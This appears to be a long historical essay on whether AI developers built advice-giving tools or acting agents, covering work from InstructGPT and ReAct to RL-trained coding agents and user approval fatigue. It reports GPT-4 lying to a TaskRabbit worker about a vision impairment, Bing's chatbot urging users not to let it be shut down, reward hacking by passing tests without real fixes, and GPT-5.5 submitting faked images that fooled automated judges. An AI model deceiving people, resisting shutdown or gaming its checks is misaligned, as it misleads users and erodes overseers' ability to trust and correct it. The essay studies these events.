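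Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions, so customers' interests helped determine what the model learned. Nearly 46% of the prompts asked it to generate text, such as a story. About 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. These figures are weak evidence that customers wanted a writer and adviser more than an agent, because OpenAI's service only returned text and people who wanted an agent had little reason to ask it for one.

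Ouyang and colleagues gave safety as a reason for the project. They argued that predicting web pages is the wrong training objective for a model meant to follow instructions helpfully and safely. They also wanted to practise a method that might help with much more powerful systems. They cited Bostrom on problems that arise only with superhuman AI, and admitted that they weren't facing those directly.

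They gave a business reason too. A petaflop/s-day is the computation that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second performs in a day. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. Using less than 2% of GPT-3's training computation, human feedback improved the model more, in customers' view, than making it 100 times larger. A laboratory with no interest in safety would have had good reason to do the same.

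The InstructGPT researchers didn't argue in their paper that answering is safer than acting. They didn't even make the model refuse dangerous requests. It usually followed an instruction even if this could lead to harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation.

### Anthropic's reasons for an assistant

Anthropic is a more informative case, because in 2021 it had no product to sell and its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. That December, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) explained in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* why they were working towards a "general-purpose, text-based assistant" that was helpful, honest and harmless.

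The assistant was useful for research because it was general. People could ask it almost anything, so it could fail in a huge number of ways, which let researchers see where their methods fell short. Most earlier work on alignment had been theoretical or had used very specialised systems. Now that capable general models existed, Askell and colleagues thought researchers should try to align them directly unless they had a good reason not to. Success would give researchers a baseline for studying more powerful systems, and if they kept failing, they could identify the hardest problems and make a better case for caution in building larger models.

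Anthropic's researchers published this safety reason for a basic design choice well before the company had customers. But it isn't the argument for tool AI. They called their system a "natural language agent" and gave no sign that they preferred an assistant because it leaves action to people. Their definition of harmlessness covers offensive remarks, help with dangerous acts and careless advice on serious matters, and it would apply equally well to a robot. They mentioned booking a flight out of concern for honesty, since the model might imply that it could book one when it couldn't.

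They also found that the model needed hardly any training to act as an assistant. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words, and put these before the user's question. The base model then answered as the AI in the conversations would. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet the larger models often refused such requests. These models had evidently learned from their training text how a helpful AI would respond.

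### The ChatGPT launch

ChatGPT combined the InstructGPT method with a conversational format. For the first stage of training, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In its launch post, OpenAI called the release a research preview, intended to gather users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI said the dialogue format lets the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests.

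In the post, OpenAI discussed safety in terms of refusals, filters and gradual release. It described the launch as a step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, meaning that it would release them in stages and learn from each. It did not present ChatGPT's inability to take actions as a safety feature or explain why ChatGPT couldn't browse the web.

Several good reasons for that omission have nothing to do with risk. The best version of WebGPT answered each question 64 times and could use up to 100 commands on each attempt, so a single reply might require 6,400 separate model outputs, and OpenAI was offering ChatGPT for free. OpenAI's training method also worked well when a person could read and judge an answer in a few minutes, which is much harder to do with a long series of actions. Google, Meta and DeepMind were developing conversational models in the same years, so OpenAI's choice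 of format was not unusual. Worry about web access may also have contributed, but the other reasons would have been enough.

### Predictors that imitate agents

By 2022, people who had followed the debate were trying to work out which of its categories base models belonged to. That September, the pseudonymous researcher Janus proposed a new category in an essay called *Simulators*. Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which determine what happens to a runner who is trying to win a race but don't share the runner's goal. Similarly, a base model can produce text about a person pursuing a goal without having that goal itself.

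The argument starts from how developers score predictions. Suppose that at a certain point in many similar stories, the traveller takes the train 70% of the time and the bus 30% of the time. If the model gives the train a probability of *q*, its average error is:

−(0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*))

The error is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave the train 99% would have an average error of 1.39. The model also can't improve its score by influencing the traveller, because somebody has already written the story. This avoids the problem that Yudkowsky and Armstrong raised in 2012, in which a program makes its forecasts come true by changing what people do.

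When people use the model to write, the software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text so far describes a schemer, a good prediction is that the schemer will keep scheming. If it records a chess game between beginners, a good prediction includes bad moves, even if the model could find better ones.

A base model therefore fits none of the old categories well. It isn't an oracle, because it will answer falsely when the text suggests a speaker who would. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about eating socks, it wrote a mock-spiritual dialogue about tasting "the essence of enlightenment". It isn't quite Karnofsky's tool either, because it doesn't compare plans and report the best one. But with the right opening text it can imitate an oracle, a tool or an agent, and a scaffold can carry out the imitated agent's decisions.

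Both sides of the 2011 exchange could find support in this. Karnofsky had been right that a very capable predictor need not have purposes of its own, and Tallinn that a simple program could turn one into something that acts. Neither had expected the predictor to learn to imitate agents from text about them, leaving little for the surrounding program to add.

Just before Janus's essay appeared, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) drew a practical conclusion from a similar idea. It proposed building AI that would help solve the alignment problem, and recommended language models because their training had already given them a great deal of information about human values. It added that "out of the box, they aren't independent agents" and so don't pursue goals of their own, and that they don't need unrestricted internet access to do this work.

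Here, three months before ChatGPT, OpenAI did cite the absence of agency as a safety advantage. But it was explaining why language models suited one kind of research, years after it had started building them for other reasons. It also expected its systems to take over more and more of that research until they could conceive, implement and study new methods themselves, while people reviewed the results. Systems doing this would be acting as agents rather than advisers, even if they worked only in the laboratory.

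The simulator reading also describes a base model much better than it describes ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning rewards the outputs that people like, in whatever proportions they occurred in the original text. Take the penalty of strength β that kept GPT-2 close to its original probabilities ρ in the 2019 experiments. The best balance between this penalty and a rating *r* makes each new probability proportional to:

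ρ × e^(*r*/β)

Suppose readers rate the ending with the bus half a point higher than the ending with the train. If β is 0.1, the value used for news summaries, this slight preference raises the probability of the bus from 30% to about 98%.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed than its base model, and gives an extreme example. OpenAI once overtrained a model to write positive text. The model came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and would end up describing one whatever the prompt. This doesn't show that the model was planning anything, but it had stopped imitating the range of things people write and steered every text toward the same subject.

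### Did human feedback make models safer?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his work on human feedback against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to had considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took little interest in the deeper problems, such as what to do when people can't tell good work from bad. He wanted to get the simple method working so that researchers could study how it fails.

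His account also bears on Amodei's claim that RLHF was the whole reason for scaling up language models. Christiano had planned to apply human feedback to language from the start. Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, a year before GPT-1, but it didn't look promising enough to continue. So the plan did exist, but it depended on better language models, which Radford and others later developed separately.

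The main objection was that human feedback had made AI easier to sell. One commenter argued that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put the effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected the reaction would have been very similar if OpenAI had only trained it to copy good conversations.

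They came somewhat closer to agreeing. Christiano accepted that an extra $10 billion was plausible once it was clear that the commenter was counting all AI investment, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Neither had a way to measure how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward the arrival of very powerful AI, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen.

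OpenAI's experiments give some evidence on whether copying would have been enough. About 73% of the time, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to a version trained only to copy demonstrations. For WebGPT, they preferred the reinforcement learning version to the copying version only 58% of the time. Human feedback made a noticeable difference to quality, though people would probably have found the copying version of InstructGPT impressive too. These tests are weaker evidence of how often a model embarrasses the company that released it, which the commenter thought mattered more to the decision to launch. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began insulting and threatening users in February 2023, he took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But he was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, and others blamed poor training data.

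Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to a rater. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study those, and that companies would have fixed the visible faults in some cruder way if it hadn't been available. This is a fair answer for research, but it is less reassuring for users, who see only the model trained with RLHF.

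Another objection was closer to the 2012 argument. Some safety researchers thought that a base model steered by carefully chosen text would be less dangerous than one that had learned to seek approval. In their view, laboratories were taking a model that had no goals and training goals into it. Christiano thought they were probably wrong about the danger if the two models were equally useful, since a base model might need to be considerably more intelligent to do the same work. He was uncertain and said the question needed experiments.

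## 2023 to 2024: software that turned chat models into agents

Critics of RLHF worried that training was giving language models goals. In early 2023, people began turning these models into agents without further training. They put a goal in the prompt, the text that a model receives, and wrote a short program to carry out the actions the model gave in its response.

### Replacing "display" with "execute"

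Suppose Ana wants to find the cheapest train to York on Friday and add it to her calendar. A simple agent scaffold would work like this:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, a list of available actions (such as searching a timetable or adding a calendar entry) and the format for writing each one.
2. The model continues the text by writing an action, such as a search for Friday's trains to York.
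3. The scaffold recognises the action and runs the matching piece of software, in this case a timetable search.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a list of trains and fares, to the end of the text.
5. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which writes the next action.
6. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished, or until it reaches a limit on steps or spending.

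On each pass, the model receives text and writes more, as it does in a chat window. It has access to the earlier steps only because the scaffold includes them in the text.

Karnofsky claimed in 2012 that programmers could separate the line that calculates an action from the line that displays or executes it, and this turned out to be true of language models. A programmer can turn Ana's agent into a tool, or back into an agent, just by changing whether the scaffold shows her the action or runs it in step 3.

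Karnofsky found this reassuring, but anyone with access to the model could choose the version that executes actions. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* had pointed out that anyone who can build a tool AGI can also build an agent AGI, and that people already wanted agents. When OpenAI sold access to models that return text, it supplied the calculation and left its customers to write the code that executes the action.

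Karnofsky had also imagined a program that works out its whole plan before reporting it, but a model in a scaffold usually chooses one action, gets the result and then chooses the next. If Ana used such a model as a tool, she would have to follow each instruction and type in what happened before it could give her the next one. A 20-step task would interrupt her 20 times, and Gwern expected people to remove this kind of delay.

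### Thoughts between actions

The best-known early version of the loop was *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It let the model write thoughts in ordinary language as well as choose actions for the scaffold to carry out. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the text and can influence what the model does next. For example, a model looking for a lamp might write that lamps are usually on desks, and then go to the nearest desk.

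The researchers tried this in two interactive environments. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated home, where the player must complete tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations to search. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the player must buy something that matches a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

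They used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and didn't train it for either task. They only put one or two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows how often each method succeeded:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM writing thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 71% | 40% |
| PaLM writing only actions | 45% | 30% |
| Agent trained to copy people or expert programs | 37% | 29% |
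| Agent trained by copying and reinforcement learning | not tested | 29% |
| Human experts | not tested | 60% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several attempts with each method. ReAct averaged 57% across six prompts, still well ahead of the other methods. The trained system it was compared with on ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task.

OpenAI's browser agents had failed in 2016 because their rewards were too sparse, but PaLM had already learned from its training text where people keep lamps and what a shop's search box is for. Anyone with access to a model like PaLM could therefore build a passable agent without training a model themselves.

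But the loop achieves little without a capable model. Researchers still use ReAct for comparison. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), it completed only 13% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to real websites might look up private information or take harmful actions, and they chose an imitation shop so that PaLM couldn't buy anything. They also argued that written thoughts help people see why an agent is doing something, which is the kind of inspection Karnofsky had hoped for from a tool. They showed that a person could correct the agent partway through by editing a thought.

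### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The agents that attracted public attention came from hobbyists. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A few days later, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI, which was little more than a hundred lines of code.

AutoGPT used GPT-4 to break a goal into steps, and could search the web, read and write files and run programs. By default, it displayed each command and waited for the user to approve it. A "continuous mode" removed that check, so a single setting moved AutoGPT most of the way from a tool to an agent. Within days, someone used this mode to run a version called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threatening messages on Twitter.

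BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One prompt had the model carry out the first task, another had it suggest new tasks based on the result, and a third had it reorder the list. The original version organised its own work like an agent, but it could only write text and update its list.

No AI laboratory had decided to build either program. OpenAI made GPT-4 and sold access to it, and other people wrote the loop. If OpenAI had limited ChatGPT to giving advice out of caution, its customers could still have made agents from the same models. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to monitor and restrict how customers used the text it sold them.

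AutoGPT was very popular with programmers for a few weeks, but it rarely finished difficult tasks. Users described it repeating the same searches, losing track of the goal and running up bills. ReAct had a similar fault. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of its wrong answers on questions that required looking things up on Wikipedia to faulty reasoning, which often meant the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

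### How small errors add up

An agent can be right nearly every time and still fail at most of its tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake anywhere ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

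A chat assistant that gives a good answer 95% of the time is useful, because the reader can ignore or correct the bad ones. The same model working alone on a 20-step task would fail almost two times in three. That failure rate is reason enough to keep a person in charge of each action, as Yudkowsky's account of ordinary software would suggest, but this argument weakens quickly as models improve. Going from 95% to 99% would hardly change the experience of chatting with the model, but it would more than double the success rate on a 20-step task.

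The calculation leaves out an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard can close it and try the next one. In *Reflect before Act* (2025), researchers had a model check its previous actions before choosing a new one, and its success rate on WebShop rose from 29% with ReAct to about 61%, slightly above the human experts. But mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, as when a model starts repeating itself, and then the calculation overestimates the agent's chance of success. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

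The hobbyists' experience suggests that weak ability, rather than restraint, kept language models tool-like. They had access to GPT-4 and no reputation to protect, and ChaosGPT's maker had no interest in caution, but they still couldn't build a reliable agent. This is close to the contrast test, because people without a laboratory's reasons for restraint got much the same result.

But the hobbyists could only write prompts and scaffolds, while a laboratory could also train the model to act. Yao and colleagues had already shown that such training might help a lot. After they trained a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on 3,000 successful examples of ReAct, it did better on the Wikipedia questions than the 540-billion version did with any prompting method they tested. So by the end of 2022, laboratories had a promising way to make better agents. Restraint may have delayed their use of it,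 though OpenAI didn't give this as a reason in anything it published in 2023.

### GPT-4 and the plugins

OpenAI treated agency as a danger when it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) listed "agentic" behaviour among the worrying abilities that might emerge in more powerful models, along with long-term planning and the pursuit of power. "Agentic" here meant things like achieving goals that nobody had spelled out, and had nothing to do with sentience.

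Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether the program, running on a rented computer with a little money, could earn more money and set up copies of itself, and found it ineffective at this. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it answered that it had a vision impairment.

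To measure the danger, ARC had built something like the "master program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Another tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and asked it for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. Prompted to alternate between thoughts, actions and results, as in ReAct, GPT-4 found alternatives that a supplier would sell.

OpenAI cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on power-seeking, and the 2008 paper by Omohundro that Karnofsky had criticised for assuming that any AI has goals. It cited neither Karnofsky nor Gwern. OpenAI clearly knew about the fear of agents, but in the system card it responded by testing a finished model and did not suggest that developers avoid the danger by building tools.

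Nine days later, OpenAI announced a way for ChatGPT to act. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in the text takes "another process". Plugins supplied that process. Companies such as Expedia and Instacart wrote descriptions of their services and the requests they accepted. OpenAI put these descriptions in ChatGPT's prompt, and ChatGPT could then write a request when a user wanted to book a flight or order food.

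Seven months before it announced plugins, OpenAI described its approach to alignment research and counted it as an advantage that language models are not independent agents "out of the box". In the plugins announcement, it used the same phrase for a limitation it was about to remove. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about research and the second about a product. But if OpenAI had valued ChatGPT for leaving action to people, it would have had to explain why it was changing its mind, and it did not. It said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out and that outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas.

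Safety affected how OpenAI released the plugins. It first gave them to a small number of users, after testers had found ways to make plugins send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but could not submit forms. WebGPT had the same limit, and Jacob Hilton, who had helped to lead WebGPT, contributed to the plugins. Another plugin ran code that ChatGPT wrote, on a sealed machine with no internet connection. OpenAI admitted that this made the plugin less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

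These drawbacks were small, and plugins from other companies made up for some of them. For example, ChatGPT could not fill in a form on a travel site, but it could send a request to a travel company's plugin.

In *AI Safety Newsletter #1* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, complained that plugins would give future AI systems easy access to the real world. About a week after OpenAI announced its plugins, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that can operate more than 5,000 apps. The Center thought competition from OpenAI had probably pushed Anthropic to do this. That is plausible, but a week is not long to build and test such a connection, so Anthropic may have been planning it already.

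### "A tool, not a creature"

On 16 May 2023, less than eight weeks after the plugins announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to GeekWire, he advised thinking of GPT-4 "as a tool, not a creature" and said people had a great deal of control over it. That week, OpenAI was extending plugins to all paying ChatGPT subscribers.

Altman meant that GPT-4 is not a living thing, though anyone who had followed the debate might have heard a promise to keep to tool AI, from a company that was giving its model ways to act. After the hearing, according to Fox News, a reporter asked how soon AI might become self-aware, and he used the phrase again, adding that people were tempted to anthropomorphise AI. He wasn't contrasting tools with agents, since something can act without being alive, as a driverless car does. His remark therefore does not count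 as citing the argument for tool AI.

### Rules for agents

By the end of 2023, OpenAI was writing about how to manage agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagined a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company running the agent could have prevented this by requiring approval for purchases.

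In this scheme, a developer can choose which actions to leave to a person. An agent might search for recipes freely but have to ask before spending money. Shavit and colleagues warned that a user who has to approve many actions will stop reading them carefully. They also warned that an agent blocked from taking an action might email someone and persuade them to take it, which was a common worry about oracles too. They recommended letting users see an agent's written reasoning, but cautioned that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down. This weakens the hope that ReAct's thoughts would show people why an agent acts.

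Shavit and colleagues also expected competition to make things worse. If one software company lets an agent write code without supervision, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all may end up with security flaws that none of them wanted. Karnofsky's critics had used similar reasoning to predict that people would build agents. Shavit and colleagues used it to argue for shared standards, so that careful companies would not lose out.

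OpenAI had never shared Karnofsky's "default picture" of AGI. As Shavit and colleagues pointed out, its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2024 OpenAI adopted a five-level scale of progress with chatbots at the bottom and agents third. *OpenAI's Intelligence Levels*, a short forum post, expressed concern that the company saw agents as the next step when it could have stayed with tools.

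"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" did not present agents as products that already worked well. It warned that even rare failures could compound over a long sequence of actions, as the reliability sum shows. In a 2024 talk about the paper, which OpenAI put online, a co-author said that current systems were "not particularly good at being agentic", but expected this to change as language models improved.

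### Anthropic's case for releasing an agent early

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. A scaffold sent it screenshots, and it replied with mouse movements, clicks and typing. OpenAI had tried much the same thing with Universe eight years earlier. Anthropic said it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the model had quickly learned to use others.

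Claude wasn't very good at using a computer. On OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone. The next best system scored 7.8%, and people usually score above 70%. If every task took 20 steps and any mistake caused failure, 14.9% would mean Claude got about 91% of its steps right.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing it anyway. It judged that Claude was not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even with control of a computer, but that future models might be. The company thought it was safer to introduce computer use with the current model than to wait for a more capable one. If people started using these agents while the stakes were low, Anthropic could find and fix problems such as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page.

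Someone persuaded by Gwern that agents would replace tools might well reason like this. But Anthropic didn't cite the debate, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the debate influenced it. Anthropic also gave up nothing by making the argument, because an early release gave it a product that its main rivals did not have. OpenAI released Operator three months later.

The argument depends on what would have happened without the release. If computer-using agents were coming soon regardless, the practice was worth having. But if laboratories were holding back and watching each other, the first release would have given the rest a reason to hurry. Anthropic had avoided that question by assuming such agents were coming, which was probably fair by late 2024. A few months later, *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of these systems, reported that agents were moving "from research prototypes to real-world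 products" (*The AI Agent Index*, 2025), and that their developers generally published much more about the agents' capabilities than about how they managed the risks.

### Scoring the predictions of 2012

In April 2023, a few days after AutoGPT appeared, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the predictions from the original debate had turned out. The post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, compared Karnofsky's default picture with the replies of Yudkowsky and Gwern.

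JP Addison thought both sides "were fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, yet was still "extremely non-agentic". He would have expected a system to need agency to become so capable, and he still thought agents would probably come. Another commenter, Habryka, objected that a model trained to predict people would pick up some of their agency, and mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.

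A commenter, RobertM, called the distinction "basically confused". He thought any system is dangerous if it can produce plans good enough to steer the future towards a narrow target, whoever carries them out. He expected other people to connect such a system to the world if its developers didn't, and noted that people on the internet had just shown how quickly this happens.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of West's post were kinder to Karnofsky. One credited him with foreseeing something like the generative AI boom so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving right in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another noted that ChatGPT interpreted ordinary requests with considerable common sense. Safety researchers had once expected it to be very hard to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room, but a language model seemed to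 interpret such a request as people meant it.

This supports a part of Karnofsky's case that hardly anyone was evaluating. Language models turned out to be good at understanding what the user wants, one of the parts of Karnofsky's program that Yudkowsky had called "magical". The commenter added that worries about AI seeking power or deceiving people were still valid, and a system that understands a request won't necessarily try to fulfil it.

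Most of these scores apply to Karnofsky's forecast. Only RobertM really addressed whether a tool would be safer, and the events of early 2023 could not settle that because GPT-4 was too weak to show what a superhuman planner would do as a tool or as an agent. The forecast was right for a few months in 2023, in that the most general AI in the world mostly displayed text for people to use. But Karnofsky had expected this because programmers could leave out the step of acting, while AutoGPT's failures suggest that the models weren't good enough to work without people.

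Only Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later advised on its governance paper, offered a way to test his prediction. He wrote on 10 April 2023 that AI was heading towards agents by default, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would be "very wrong" if, without such coordination, the most advanced systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions on their own or learn as they went along.

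Kokotajlo has already passed his test, although its deadline is April 2028. He would have failed only if all of those conditions had held, and the one about long series of actions stopped holding years early. By June 2025, as Willison recorded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had agents that could edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Willison once left OpenAI's Codex alone to fix a fault on his website, and in just over four minutes it produced a repair and a test that passed. Agents now work unattended for much longer.

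It is less clear whether the condition about learning was met. The agents of 2025 mostly carried lessons forward by writing notes to themselves, while their weights stayed the same. But nobody coordinated to hold agents back, and laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to act instead of waiting for better scaffolds.

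## 2025 to 2026: models trained to act, and the limits placed on them

By the start of 2025, laboratories were rewarding models for finishing long tasks with real software. An agent still needs a scaffold to carry out its actions, but training now provides much of its skill in choosing actions and recovering when one goes wrong.

### One training episode

Laboratories publish few details of this training, but an episode on a coding task goes roughly like this. Suppose a ticket website charges passengers twice if they press "Pay" twice.

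1. The developer puts a copy of the website's code on an isolated computer and gives the model a description of the fault. The developer also holds back some tests that the repaired code will have to pass.
2. The model writes a command, such as a search for every file that mentions payments. The scaffold runs it and returns the results.
3. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the website's own tests. One fails, so it reads the error message and tries a different change.
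4. After perhaps 40 steps, the model writes that it has finished, or it reaches a limit.
5. A grading program runs the hidden tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
6. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task. The developer compares the rewards and adjusts the model's numbers.

In a common version of the last step, each attempt gets a weight equal to its own reward minus the group's average reward:

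*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The adjustment makes every choice in a successful attempt a little more likely and every choice in a failed one a little less likely. Over many thousands of tasks, the adjustments to choices that made no difference roughly cancel out, leaving useful habits such as running the tests before stopping.

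This works only if some attempts succeed, and OpenAI's browser agents of 2016 hardly ever succeeded on harder tasks. If all eight attempts score 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in eight. Training on text prediction first lets a model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

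Rewarding the final result also helps with the small errors that ruined AutoGPT's longer tasks. An attempt that goes wrong at step 12 and recovers by step 20 earns the full reward, so the model gets practice at recovering. But the reward can go to the wrong behaviour, as it did in the boat race, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A model that makes the tests pass without repairing the payment page also scores 1.

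### What Gwern got right

Gwern thought little of reinforcement learning as a way to start from scratch, but he called it "the least bad way to learn how to control something complex". Developers came to use it in much this way, to teach already trained models to control a computer.

Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best evidence for the intelligence argument. It spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with references. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, and that it had learned to plan a search and to backtrack when a line of enquiry failed. In 2021, the best version of WebGPT had learned to browse just by copying people. Deep Research is still an oracle to its user, because it produces only a report. But as Gwern predicted, it gives better answers because it can choose what to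 read next.

As with GPT-3, the argument is less accurate about where the knowledge comes from. The model repairing the ticket website learned from a fixed collection of text what a payment is and how programmers usually prevent double charges. Reinforcement learning taught it to use that knowledge over 40 steps.

The finished model would be just as intelligent if it only printed its fix for a programmer to apply, like a Go program that only displays its moves. We need Gwern's economic argument to explain why laboratories sell models that act.

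### Reasons given at launch

The companies mostly gave economic reasons for building agents. OpenAI said Operator, released in January 2025, would save people time on everyday tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries, and give businesses new ways to reach customers. It offered Deep Research to people doing demanding work in fields like finance, science and engineering, and called it a step towards AGI that could produce new research. In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs code on a programmer's own computer. Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding to improve future models.

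These products launched with safety limits. Besides asking for confirmation, Operator refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. Claude Code asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Deep Research needed fewer such limits because it mostly read sources.

The companies had these limits ready on the first day, so they planned them in advance rather than adding them after an accident with the product. Operator's limits may have come from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, who had recommended thirteen months earlier that agents ask before spending money. But OpenAI applied this advice to a product it had already decided would act, so the safety reasoning shaped the product's limits.

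### From 2.5% to 41.3%

How much a company gains by removing the person depends on how often the agent succeeds alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured this most directly in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought finished projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analyses, from freelancers and gave AI agents the instructions and files the freelancers had started with. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories of work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

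Human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the job they had paid for. The score is the percentage of projects judged acceptable. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs conversation with the client, so the index measures what an agent can do without anyone correcting it.

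In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Chinese technology news outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that a later agent reached about 4% and that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better training doesn't explain all of this. By July the scaffold included a second agent that played a demanding client. It checked the files against the instructions and sent them back until it approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, against $50 for the other models. Even so, the other models had the same kind of scaffold, and the best of them scored only about half as high.

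A model can do well on the index and still fall short at real work. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, some of its own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

Someone who uses an agent that succeeds two times in five still has to work out which attempts succeeded, and this can be hard. In July's tests, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, and only a person who opened the model itself could tell they were fake. Automated judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did, according to 新智元. People will be tempted to stop checking an agent that succeeds this often, but it fails too often to go unchecked.

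### Do people still check?

Sotala and Yampolskiy had worried that people would stop checking what an AI did, and Gwern predicted that people would check a tool's answers less as they came to trust it. Claude Code is a good place to test this because it has repeatedly asked many people to approve its actions. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests for permission, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

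Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

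The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working on a real project. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. The drop is the clearest evidence so far that asking people for approval wears out their attention, as Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023.

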